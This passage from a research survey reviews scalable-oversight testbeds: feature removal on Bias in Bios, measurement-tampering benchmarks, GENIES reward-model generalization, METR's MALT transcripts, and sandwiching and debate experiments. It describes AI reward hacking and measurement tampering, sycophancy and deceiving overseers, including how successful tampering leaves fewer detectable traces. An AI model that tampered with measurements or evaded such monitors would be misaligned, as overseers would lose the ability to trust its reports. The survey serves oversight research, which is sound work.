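| Training on balanced data | 95.1% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 90.5% |

Removing features raised average accuracy by only 3 to 6 points, compared with 27 on Pythia. The scores for gender fell to almost 50%, so the removal got rid of the cue, but it seems to have also damaged the classifier's ability to recognize professions. Retraining repaired this, and the final results are about as good as those from training on balanced data. So the method works on larger models too, but a simpler baseline, linear probing on a small number of autoencoder features, performs almost as well on the larger Gemma.

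Yin and colleagues also propose a faster way to find the influential features, using regression. On Gemma-2-9B, it took about two minutes, including retraining, instead of almost 18, with similar accuracy. These times exclude the manual work of deciding which features concern gender.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) instead uses a language model to judge which features are unrelated to the intended task. It also adds a second dataset of Amazon reviews, labelled by product category and rating. An autoencoder's score is the share of the gap between ordinary training and training on balanced data that it closes, much like the score for weak-to-strong training.

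By this measure, the original 55 features recovered about 86% of the gap. *SAEBench* (2025) includes a version of the test in its standard set for comparing autoencoders. This is a reasonable use of Bias in Bios because the unwanted concept is known and the test is mainly meant to measure how cleanly an autoencoder isolates it. In oversight, however, identifying the unwanted concept may be the hardest part.

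### Telling "true" from "what smart people believe"

Marks illustrated this difficulty in his original post with two classifiers. One judges whether a statement is true, according to the best guess of a model smarter than any person, and the other judges whether smart people think it is true. They agree on everything that smart people can reliably check, such as whether Paris is the capital of France. Marks expected that finding the influential features would go mostly fine but that interpreting them would "completely fail".

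People understand a feature mainly from the text that activates it and the words it promotes. A feature for "true" and a feature for "believed by smart people" would both be active on the statement about Paris. They would differ only on statements that smart people get wrong. A person reading those examples would see the "true" feature active on statements that looked false, and might well remove the wrong feature. Marks worried that the method would replace the problem of choosing between two classifiers with an equally hard choice between two features. Gender is an easier case because anybody can see that a feature for female names has nothing to do with being a nurse.

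He suggested developing better ways to interpret features, for instance by studying how each one interacts with others in the network. He also suggested looking for problems in which the unwanted feature is easy to spot. For example, if a classifier is supposed to report whether a diamond is still in a vault but always depends on features about the security camera, a person has good reason to be suspicious.

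Simple sycophancy might be one of the easier problems. A classifier that should judge whether an answer is correct has little reason to use a feature for the user's stated opinion, and a person could recognize that feature without knowing the right answer. One commenter proposed a similar warning sign, a feature for how smart the person asking is. Marks thought this was roughly the hope, but said it could still be hard with current techniques to tell features for expert-level intelligence from features for correctness. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats it as an open problem to show that particular internal features correspond to robust alignment and not superficial heuristics.

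The autoencoders in the original experiment also left 1% to 15% of the variation in Pythia's activations unexplained, and a cue in that remainder wouldn't appear on the list of features a person reviews. Finding no suspicious features is therefore weaker evidence than finding some. In 2025, Marks agreed with a description of autoencoders as a useful way to make partial sense of activations, more like clustering than a way to find the directions a model actually uses.

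### The dispute over "scalable oversight"

Marks presented his problem as a way to apply interpretability to scalable oversight. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, liked the research but objected to calling it scalable oversight. He understood the term to mean getting better at judging what a model does in a particular case, and saw determining whether the model would behave badly in some other case as a separate problem. He argued that if the term covered both, solving scalable oversight would solve the whole safety problem.

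Marks mostly agreed and edited the post but kept its title. He defended the connection by describing two ways his approach could help an overseer judge particular outputs. It could produce detectors for specific kinds of bad behaviour, such as tampering with measurements. It could also show which outputs deserve closer scrutiny. For example, if a model's activations suggested that it was focusing suspiciously on one camera, someone could check that camera and perhaps find tampering they would otherwise have missed.

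Under Shlegeris's distinction, the biography experiment concerns misgeneralization, because it tests whether people can detect and correct a classifier that has learned the wrong rule from correct labels. Anyone can read a biography of a male nurse and label it correctly, so nothing in the experiment would be hard for an overseer to judge. The uses Marks describes would count as scalable oversight, but the experiment doesn't test them.

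### Less obvious cues

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied hiring decisions rather than biographies. Simple instructions not to discriminate had worked in controlled tests, but failed when the researchers added realistic details such as company names and descriptions of company culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between racial or gender groups. Neutralizing the directions in the models' activations that correlated with race and gender reduced the bias to below 2.5% in every case, and usually below 1%. The researchers found those directions with a simple synthetic dataset, so the result is good evidence that an internal correction can carry over from an artificial setting to a more realistic one. However, they already knew which cues to remove.

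*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to what Hua asked for. It uses autoencoder features to predict what a model would learn from Dolci, an open dataset of preferred and rejected answers, before the model is trained on it. The method groups related features and finds the groups that are more active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. An AI model describes each group, and a person browses the examples and decides what the model being trained shouldn't learn.

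They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on the data to check the predictions. Across the whole dataset, predicted changes in features explained about 90% of the variation in the actual changes. For particular kinds of prompt, they explained 58%, perhaps because many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. The method showed that the data rewarded complying with some unsafe requests and going along with users' speculative ideas about physics, and the trained model did become less safe and more sycophantic in those areas.

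One of the remedies they tested subtracts the unwanted concept from the reward:

new reward = old reward − λ · s

Here, s measures how strongly an answer expresses the concept, and λ sets the size of the penalty. This was among the most reliable ways to stop the model from picking up excessive formatting.

These cues are more realistic than gender in Bias in Bios, because nobody planted them and the preference labels favoured the wrong behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues could find this systematic label error by looking at which behaviour the labels favoured. But a person still had to recognize the error, and someone who found the speculative physics convincing could have read the same examples and concluded that the labels were right.

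## Measurement tampering and GENIES

Overseers often know where their judgement is reliable. A reviewer may trust their verdicts on short programs but doubt those on long ones, without knowing which of the doubtful verdicts are wrong. Two language-model testbeds from 2023 imitate this situation with labels that are reliable on easy examples and missing or unreliable on harder ones.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) is about a kind of reward hacking in which an AI makes several measurements of its work indicate success when it has failed. The researchers built four text datasets with tampering already in them, instead of training an AI to tamper, and recorded what really happened in each example.

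### Real and fake positives

Each example consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements, and a ground-truth label that the designers use only for scoring and for estimating a performance ceiling. The trusted set contains only easy examples, and all their measurements are correct. The untrusted set is broader and harder, and its measurements are sometimes wrong. An example whose measurements are all positive is a real positive if the desired outcome occurred and a fake positive if it didn't.

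A detection method can use the texts, the measurements and the split between the two sets. It then has to give real positives higher scores than fake ones. The researchers grade it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which here has a simple meaning:

AUROC = P(a random real positive scores higher than a random fake positive)

Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect detector scores 1, and a detector that tends to rank the fakes above the real ones scores below 0.5. Calculating the score doesn't require choosing a cut-off, though using the detector would.

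The trusted set contains no known cases of tampering. Labeling such a case would require another measurement that the AI had not tampered with, and Roger and colleagues wanted methods that would still work if the AI could tamper with that one too.

### A diamond in a vault

In the simplest dataset, each text is a short Python program. A list called a vault starts with a diamond in it, then a "protector" and a "robber" each take some actions. The true label is whether the diamond is still in the list at the end. The program measures this indirectly, by checking whether the shiniest item is as shiny as a diamond, whether the hardest is as hard as a diamond, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when it prints the vault's contents.

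| What happens | Shine | Hardness | Printed text | Diamond in vault | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does anything | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Real positive |
| The robber takes the diamond | No | No | No | No | Negative |
| The robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock | No | Yes | No | No | Mixed |
| The same, and the protector rewrites the code for shine and printing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Fake positive |

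The researchers generated these programs from 29 easy and 76 hard action templates. Trusted programs use only the easy templates, which never produce a fake positive. They made eight versions of the dataset, each with 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training programs. About 10% of the untrusted programs are fake positives, and 15% have mixed measurements.

The other three datasets have the same structure:

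- **Generated stories.** GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target and sometimes plans to fool the auditor instead. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what the auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records.
- **Text properties.** A text comes with a list of conditions, each of which triggers changes to the text if it holds. The task is to tell whether the last condition holds, and the measurements look for the changes it would cause, which other conditions can imitate.
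- **Function correctness.** The task is to tell whether a program is correct, and the measurements are its results on a handful of test cases, which a faulty program can pass.

### Looking for the fakes

The more successful methods start with a language model fine-tuned to predict the measurements, including the misleading ones. Roger and colleagues hoped that a model would have to work out whether the diamond was there to predict the measurements. If so, its internal features should contain the answer, and the remaining problem is to find it.

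Probing for evidence of tampering, the best method on most of the datasets, trains a probe (a single layer on top of the model's features) to tell trusted examples from mixed ones, where the measurements disagree. Disagreement probably means that someone tampered with some of the measurements and failed with the rest, and the hope is that the model's features are similar when tampering fully succeeds. Dirtiness probing trains a probe to tell trusted positives from all the untrusted positives, on the theory that fake positives look less like the trusted ones than real positives do. A third method removes the direction in the features that separates positive from negative measurements, then trains a probe on the trusted set using what is left. The fourth, exclusion fine-tuning, trains the model to predict each measurement separately, but leaves out the untrusted positives when training it to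 predict whether all the measurements are positive.

The researchers also tried a close relative of last-layer retraining. They kept the features of the model that predicts measurements and trained a new probe on the trusted set. On the generated stories, the probe scored clearly below 0.5, meaning it ranked fakes above real positives more often than not. Unlike the balanced set used on Waterbirds, the trusted set has no conflict cases, so a probe can fit every label by predicting the measurements, which the features were trained to do. The failure is therefore weak evidence about how last-layer retraining performs with its usual data, but an overseer would lack those data.

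| Dataset | Training examples | AUROC for predicting individual measurements | Detection of fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 25,000 per version | 0.97 | All four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | 3,825 | 0.92 | The three probing methods beat them |
| Text properties | 5,313 | 0.84 | Two of the probing methods beat them |
| Function correctness | 113,560 | 0.77 | No method beat them |

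The ceiling for comparison is a probe trained on the true labels. The paper contradicts itself about how close the methods came to this ceiling on the diamond data. In the results section, all four fall well short of it, but in the summary table they are close. In the paper's appendices, probing for evidence of tampering scores 0.93 (Daniels and colleagues give the originally reported score as 0.95), dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Since no ceiling can be higher than 1, the best method was within about 0.07 of it. However, a detector with a score of 0.93 still puts 7 pairs in 100 in the wrong order, which would be seven times as many mistakes as a ceiling probe that got 1 pair in 100 wrong.

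On the stories, the ceiling was almost perfect and the best method scored 0.86, so the paper's later remark that methods almost matched the ceiling on both datasets is too generous. But when Daniels and colleagues reran the same method in 2025, it scored 0.985 on the diamond data and 0.961 on the stories. They suspect the difference comes from random starting values and data order. If so, chance alone cut the mistakes on the stories from 14 pairs in 100 to 4. As with ordinary training on Waterbirds, small differences between scores from separate papers mean very little.

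Roger and colleagues also disguised the diamond programs by replacing Python keywords, symbols and common words with random letters. Detection scores stayed much the same, which they took as a hint that the models mostly relied on patterns unrelated to what they had learned about code in pretraining. If so, this is a problem for a testbed meant to show whether researchers can draw out what a model already understands.

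### How tampering differs from a spurious cue

Roger and colleagues compared their problem with several older ones, including spurious correlation and domain adaptation (adjusting a model to new, unlabelled data). Most of their comparison is below.

| Feature of the problem | Spurious correlation | Domain adaptation | Measurement tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted data on which measurements always match the truth | No | Yes | Yes |
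| Wider data without true labels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Several imperfect measurements on the wider data | Partly | No | Yes |
| Measurements often caused by the truth | No | No | Yes |
| Natural datasets | Yes | Yes | Partly |

The first two rows lump together rather different image benchmarks, since HappyFaces has both kinds of data and Waterbirds has neither.

Methods that upsample cases where the cue and the truth disagree, as on Waterbirds, can't work directly for measurement tampering, because a fake positive has the same measurements as a real one and nobody knows which positives are fake.

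The mixed examples partly make up for this. From them, the overseer can tell that something went wrong, though not which of the clean-looking results are false. But this only helps if failed tampering leaves traces that honest failures don't. Roger and colleagues think this is roughly true of the diamond programs and the stories. It isn't true of function correctness, where an honest but faulty program often passes some tests and fails others, or of text properties, where measurements can disagree by chance. The methods did better on the first two datasets, but those are also the ones where models could predict the measurements well, so either difference could be the reason.

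The row about causes gives some reason for optimism. A diamond makes the shine reading high, so keeping track of the diamond can help a model predict the reading. A duck doesn't produce the water behind it, so a network can learn about the water without learning anything about ducks.

Sycophancy has less of this structure. A preference dataset often has only one measurement of each answer, the rater's choice, and a second rater with the same misconception would add little. Roger and colleagues mainly have in mind concrete, short-term outcomes that people can measure in several ways, such as whether a power plant is generating electricity. They accept that the approach would miss an AI that was quietly doing poor alignment research, because people may not recognize good research until the problem is solved.

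### Dataset requirements and the lack of optimization

Roger and colleagues set three main requirements for their datasets:

1. A language model can learn to predict the measurements accurately on both sets.
2. The same model can learn to predict the truth accurately if it gets the true labels.
3. There are several measurements, and predicting them depends on first working out the truth.

Function correctness falls short of the first two requirements, since the models were poor at predicting either the test results or whether the program was right. Every method failed on it, but this is therefore weak evidence against the methods. The third requirement matters most for the approach, and the researchers say that no simple test can confirm it.

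They also avoided asking a strong model what happened, even though this would solve at least some of the datasets and is how they got the true labels for the stories. On harder problems, they expect a model would answer with what people would believe.

The biggest gap between these datasets and real reward hacking is one that Roger and colleagues admit themselves. All the tampering is fixed in advance, and no AI was trained to evade the detectors. This matters especially for their best method, because it learns from failed attempts. Suppose an AI tries to tamper with three measurements, and each attempt succeeds with probability s, independently of the others. The chances of complete and partial success are:

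all three succeed: s³

one or two succeed: 1 − s³ − (1 − s)³

| Chance that each attempt succeeds | Complete success (fake positive) | Partial success (mixed) | Mixed examples per 100 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 75.0% | 600 |
| 90% | 72.9% | 27.0% | 37 |
| 99% | 97.0% | 3.0% | 3 |

As the AI gets better at tampering, successful fakes become more common and the examples of partial tampering that could expose them almost disappear. Reinforcement learning would push in this direction anyway, since mixed measurements earn less reward than clean ones. Roger and colleagues foresaw this problem and suggested having people write examples of partial tampering, or training a version of the model to tamper clumsily in a safe environment. The first suggestion would bring back hand-made examples, which might not resemble what a capable AI would do.

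### GENIES

An overseer could instead train a reward model only on answers that people can judge with confidence, and rely on it to judge harder ones by the same standard. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested how well this works using 69 pairs of datasets, which they call distribution shifts. For each pair, they trained a reward model on the source dataset and tested whether it could choose the better of two responses in the target dataset.

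Six of the eight categories in GENIES are "extreme" shifts, meaning large changes in things such as subject, difficulty or language. One shift goes from Python programming to US history. The other two categories are "probing" shifts, which test for particular failures, such as imitating human mistakes. In one probing shift, the better response is always shorter in the source dataset and always longer in the target.

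To separate learning the wrong rule from lacking the ability, Clymer and colleagues divide a model's accuracy by an estimate of what it could achieve:

elicitation = S / T

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

S is the model's accuracy on the target after training on the source. T is the best accuracy reached by training on up to 650 examples of the target task, with any misleading cues removed. Z is the accuracy of a rule that needs no training and picks whichever response is more predictable under the original language model.

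For example, a reward model trained on Python problems got 42.4% on questions whose instructions asked for a wrong answer. The untrained rule got 18.4%, and the model could reach 95.2% with suitable training. Its elicitation is therefore 45% and its differential elicitation is 25%. The model did worse than guessing, even though its differential elicitation was positive. Random guesses scored 36% differential elicitation on another shift with the same target, and 52% on the one that reverses the length cue, because the untrained rule did so badly on both. Any differential score should therefore be compared with the score for guessing.

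Reward models based on LLaMA-30B often did surprisingly well on the extreme shifts. The one trained on Python got 84% on US history. But after training on ordinary questions and instructions, one reward model favoured blatantly disobedient responses if the instruction mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying. Others favoured accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, or favoured answers that repeated human misconceptions.

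Clymer and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to favour the kind of character that appears in internet text, rather than to check whether a response followed the instruction. The trained models agreed with an untrained rule that picks the more predictable text on 70% of test examples, but chose the correct response on only 66%. The reason is less clear. How well predictability worked on the training data correlated only weakly (about 0.2) with how much the models relied on it afterwards, and this correlation should be stronger if predictability were simply a spurious cue.

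The GENIES benchmark consists of 15 varied shifts, chosen partly because standard fine-tuning did badly on them. The best method on it, mass mean shift, finds the difference between a model's average internal activations for good and bad responses, and uses that difference to score new responses. Mass mean shift averaged 12% differential elicitation, out of a possible 48%, compared with 4% for standard fine-tuning. This comparison is a little unfair to standard fine-tuning because of how the shifts were chosen.

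On 6 of the 15 shifts, even mass mean shift was close to chance or below it. Judging by its scores relative to guessing, these include the tests of disobedience for a reward, human misconceptions and requests for wrong answers. In another of the six, the task is to pick which of two Reddit comments got more upvotes. A student who checked a sample from that dataset agreed with the label on only 14 of 23 examples, so failing on it may be weak evidence about whether a model follows instructions.

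### Testing the wind-tunnel argument

Nobody can easily check how a reward model performs on tasks that people can't judge. Clymer and colleagues argue that loose analogies can still help, much as wind tunnels and pressure chambers help engineers predict how aircraft parts will perform in flight. They reason that if developers can control how models generalize across many different shifts, they are more likely to manage it when the stakes are higher, even if no single shift closely resembles the real problem.

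The GENIES results allow a partial test of whether success on extreme shifts predicts success on probing shifts. Models trained on the source datasets from extreme shifts averaged 48% accuracy on eight probing targets, about the same as guessing, and four of the eight results were below 50%. Results also varied widely for a single source. Models trained on visual puzzles scored 94% on a test of sycophancy and 13% on a test of common human reasoning errors. Success on the extreme shifts was a poor guide to these probing results, although the researchers may have picked the eight examples to make that point.

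The ranking of methods didn't carry over well from the extreme shifts to the probing shifts either, with a rank correlation of about −0.2 across eight methods. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction in the model's activations that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. It was the worst method on the extreme shifts, with an average differential elicitation of −20%, and the best on the probing shifts, with 16%. Standard fine-tuning and mass mean shift tied for first place on the extreme shifts, so those results wouldn't have helped a developer choose between them. They scored 9% and 14% on the probing shifts, where guessing scored 8%.

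The analogy is stronger across model sizes. Accuracy on the 69 shifts correlated at 0.95 between the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA and the 30-billion one, and at 0.74 between a 3-billion-parameter model and the largest. So experiments on a small model can reveal a fair amount about a larger one, at least when the larger model is no more than about ten times the size.

Engineers also know how to scale up measurements from a small model of a wing, and they can compare the predictions with real flights. Alignment researchers have no similar rules for extrapolating from US history questions to problems beyond human ability, and without trustworthy labels on those problems, they can't check their predictions. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a model can succeed on every GENIES target by imitating human judgement, so the targets can't be used to test how a reward model would judge work that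 people would misjudge. They also point out that a reward model used for training has to hold up in the worst case.

GENIES is still useful for finding failures, and one of its side results is encouraging for overseers who can get a few reliable labels. For most of the shifts GENIES tested, including a sycophancy test, replacing 6 of 650 training examples with examples from the target completely changed how the model generalized. But models kept relying on length even when a tenth of the training examples contradicted it.

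### Newer datasets and results

Both 2023 papers used models that are now very old, and later work has tested the same ideas on newer ones. Canavan and colleagues, including Roger, found no reliable method, either among those that learn from easy labelled examples or among those that use no labels.

One task was to spot malicious computer commands after training on a set in which 99% or 100% of the commands were safe, a realistic proportion for rare misbehaviour. No method trained on that set got an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained only on simple comparisons of numbers, which are only loosely analogous to the task, reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but just 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. In another test, the methods had to judge whether politicians' statements and similar claims were factually correct, and nearly all of them gave answers that matched the claims'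 political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods were also about as confident on statements of political values, which have no correct answer, as on maths problems.

Canavan and colleagues think earlier datasets made such methods look better than they are, and warn that their own could do the same. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* gives a simple case where such methods are certain to fail. If someone happens to prefer poems that mention the sun, a method that relies on the model's own concept of a good poem cannot discover this.

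There has been more progress on steering what a model learns when the labels fit two rules. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* describes a method that finds the directions in a model's activations for an unwanted concept and removes them during fine-tuning, so the model has to rely on something else. The method made models less sensitive to spurious cues that were present in every training example, as they are in a trusted set. It also reduced the broader misalignment that models develop when trained to write insecure code. But the unwanted concept has to be identified first, and for measurement tampering that would mean distinguishing "the diamond is there" from "the measurements show the diamond is there" inside the model.

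MALT is the closest thing to a more realistic successor for detection. METR (2025) released it because no public datasets of such incidents had known answers in realistic agent settings. It contains 10,919 labelled transcripts of AI agents working on software and research tasks. In some, the agents exploit the task in unintended ways, either naturally or because they were prompted to misbehave. Developers can use the transcripts to measure how often a monitor catches cheating. The transcripts are much more lifelike than programs about a diamond, but like the tampering datasets, they are fixed.

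## Sandwiching

In the testbeds described so far, researchers built the overseer's mistakes into the data or took them from a weaker model. In a sandwiching experiment, the overseers are non-experts who make their own mistakes. They try to get good work out of a model that knows more than they do, and experts who know more than the model check the result at the end. The name comes from the model's place between the two groups.

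Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed the design in 2021. Her main example was health advice from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-3's training text contained far more about illness than most people on an internet forum know, but the model tended to imitate a random internet user instead of giving its best advice. Cotra asked how people who knew less medicine than that text contained could get the model's best advice, and how they could tell whether they had succeeded.

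### Choosing a project

Cotra wanted tasks with no simple, automatic measure of success. Go is a poor choice, even though AlphaGo Zero plays it better than any person, because wins and losses already provide all the feedback required for training. Writing code, answering physics questions and translating are better choices. In one of her examples, experienced programmers train a model to solve puzzles, then people who can't program try to train it to the same standard. In another, people who know only one of the two languages supervise a translation using a dictionary.

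The method also has to extend to other subjects, so it can't depend on what the researchers know about one of them. It shouldn't need much more human work for a model 10 or 100 times as big. Cotra thought language models would probably suit the purpose better than image classifiers, because they are closer to outperforming some people at interesting real-world work. Waterbirds would fail her test at the start, because almost anyone can check the network's answers.

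These rules make a project harder than it needs to be, since a company that wanted a good coding model would simply hire programmers to supervise it. One commenter on the proposal stressed that training must not involve the experts or any data from them, and Cotra agreed. The commenter also gave an 80% chance that nobody would find a general solution without a major conceptual advance. Cotra thought it was too early to tell, since hardly anyone had tried. The commenter replied that people had faced similar problems for centuries. For example, a business owner who knows no law usually gets a worse contract, even with a lawyer's help, than one who knows the law.

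### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment in 2022. They hired ten people through a data-labelling company, and each person answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the help of a chat assistant, then another 100 alone. Five worked on MMLU, a set of exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other five worked on QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words. Reading a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five minutes, so they needed the assistant to find the relevant parts.

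Participants knew that the assistant was capable but unreliable, and they could question it however they liked. Some asked about each possible answer separately and reset the conversation in between, to see whether the assistant contradicted itself. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and then searched the story for them.

| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
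| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model beat the model's best score by about ten points on both tasks, and beat their own unaided scores by much more.

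The experiment was easier than real oversight in one respect, because participants saw the right answer after each question. They don't seem to have learned much from this, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. The researchers also left out one person from each of the two groups of five. Those two had scored 84% and 89% without help, well above the model, so they weren't really non-experts. But Bowman and colleagues admit that leaving them out made it harder to see cases in which the assistant was no help.

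Participants became overconfident on MMLU when they had the assistant. Their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. The overconfidence was worst among the answers they were surest of. On 84 questions, the combined vote had the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right, so about 16 were wrong when we would expect one. The vote got 22 questions wrong altogether, so an expert who checked only the low-confidence answers would have missed most of the mistakes.

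The assistant also agreed with people too readily. It accepted their corrections, which helped when they had found a real error, but it also went along with their misunderstandings. Nobody had deliberately built this sycophancy into the experiment.

### Knowing when to defer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, offer a less encouraging explanation of these results. Participants may often have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This takes no skill at judging the model's work, but it can beat both the person and the model if each knows things that the other doesn't. If k is the share of questions the person knows and m is the model's accuracy on the others, the pair's accuracy is:

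k + (1 − k)m

The MMLU scores are close to what participants would get by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. With four choices per question, someone who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 57%, as the participants did alone. If that person accepted the model's direct answers instead of guessing, and the model got 57.2% of those questions right, the score would be 75.6%. Participants using the model actually scored 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, since the questions people don't know are probably harder for the model too. Still, this strategy could explain most of the gain without anyone having caught the model in a mistake.

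The gain would also shrink as models improved. The same person would add 18 points to a model that was right 57% of the time, but only 4 to one that was right 90% of the time. The gain would be even smaller if the better model already knew some of what the person knows.

Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of this strategy in the original conversations. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examining the assistant had made people more accurate, we might expect more messages before right answers. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because people probably also spend longer on questions they find hard.

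On QuALITY, conversation length had no clear connection with accuracy. The formula predicts a score of 72%, about five points below participants' actual score. Participants could check quotations against the story, so some of that difference probably came from oversight.

### Two experiments on confirmation bias

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiments with questions most participants were unlikely to know the answers to. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers, and the AI was right on three-quarters of them. Participants knew the AI was usually but not always right. The researchers worried about confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what we already believe. Someone who expects the AI to be right may read the evidence as supporting its answer.

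In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions before and after talking to an OpenAI chat model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. If they had accepted the model's direct answers, they would have scored 75%.

This experiment can be scored like a group-robustness benchmark. The model's answer is the cue, and the conflict cases are the questions the model got wrong. The accuracy for each group can be calculated from the published figures.

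| Questions | Number | Accepting every answer | People after talking to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's direct answer right | 576 | 100% | about 82% |
| Model's direct answer wrong | 192 | 0% | 37.5% |
| All | 768 | 75% | 71% |

Participants correctly answered 72 questions that the model had got wrong, but they failed to accept about 100 of its right answers. In 20 of the 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation and didn't openly contradict itself afterwards, so participants had little left to correct. In another 40, participants found contradictions in the model's replies or combined replies to work out the answer. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions probably wouldn't work against a model that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

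Half of the participants had also seen the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. But they did clearly better on the questions the model had got wrong. Researchers who work on Waterbirds would call this a success, because accuracy improved in the worst group without falling on average. However, this comparison wasn't planned in advance, so it should be repeated.

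The second experiment gave people much more time. The researchers chose 106 freelancers who had worked carefully on a trial task. Over several weeks, each answered 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning before they started. Half also got a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

People with the list scored 73% and people without it scored 74%. Ten others who did the same research without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%. So neither GPT-4's answers nor its suggestions seem to have helped, and all three groups did slightly worse than GPT-4 alone. The suggestions may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to be useful. Individual ability mattered more. Two of the ten people without AI scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, while two others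 scored 50% and 58%.

More worryingly, 20 minutes of research made people more confident, on average, in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. This happened even among people who were promised $15 for each correct answer. Confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research did help people tell the two apart.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias: people may have found support for one of GPT-4's claims and taken it as support for its conclusion. That is plausible, but the web pages they found might have supported the wrong answer anyway. The ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers were no more accurate, which is a small reason to doubt that seeing them did much harm. A better test would have a large group research the same questions without seeing an AI answer and would compare how confident the two groups became in the same mistakes.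 Recchia and colleagues also caution that their results apply only to the simple methods they tried and are little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

### Debate with human judges

Other researchers proposed a more elaborate method, debate, in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixed record. Short debates in 2022 didn't help people answer QuALITY questions. In 2023, debate did better than a single AI or human adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without a hidden text, debate between AI models didn't consistently do better than letting an AI judge answer directly.

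Carro and colleagues tested debate on ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, including the history of supersonic aircraft. They recruited 507 people, chosen so that about half began with a false belief about their subject. In the main debate condition, each person read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one side, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The best results came from combining several people's judgements after a debate, weighted by confidence, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

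The improvement from debate is less impressive than it looks. There were only two answers, so people guessing at random after the debate would have scored 50%. More than half of the rise could therefore come from making people doubt their earlier beliefs. The adviser was also a weak comparison, because it argued for the wrong side half the time. Recchia and colleagues argue for comparing oversight methods with an adviser that defends its own answer. In 2025, they knew of no public test in which any method had beaten such an adviser with human judges and a modern frontier model.

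The new debate experiment doesn't provide one. Five commercial models that Carro and colleagues used as AI judges scored between about 85% and 93% on the same questions before reading any debate. People would have done far better by accepting one of these models' answers than by judging the debates. Debate could still be useful, because it is meant to help when an AI's own answer isn't trustworthy.

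Debate also had mixed effects on the AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop may be due to chance. Researchers who replace the non-experts with a weaker model to save time can't assume the model will respond to a method as people do.

### Compared with Waterbirds

Sandwiching reproduces the overseer's side of the problem better than Waterbirds does, because the mistakes are real and nobody has to know the cue beforehand. Bowman and colleagues didn't list in advance the questions on which their assistant would mislead people. Recchia and colleagues fixed how often the AI would be wrong, but not which wrong answers people would believe.

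Researchers who follow Cotra's rules also hide the correct answers until the end, which is stricter than the usual practice on Waterbirds. Bowman and colleagues relaxed this rule.

The main disadvantage of sandwiching is cost. Recchia and colleagues paid $17.50 per question in their second experiment, or $840 per person and about $89,000 in total before bonuses. They spent that money and several weeks testing one list of suggestions. Refitting a network's last layer on Waterbirds takes very little computing, so researchers can easily try many versions of a method.

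The results are also noisy. With only 100 questions, a score of 75% could be off by as much as eight points because of the choice of questions alone. Small changes in procedure may matter too. Among the first 67 freelancers, those with GPT-4's list did significantly worse than those without it. After the instructions were improved and bonuses were added, the difference disappeared among the remaining 39. Because the second group was smaller, it is hard to tell whether these changes were the reason.

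Like Waterbirds, most of these experiments leave out optimization against the overseer. The assistants had finished training before the participants used them, and nobody rewarded the assistants for persuading those participants.

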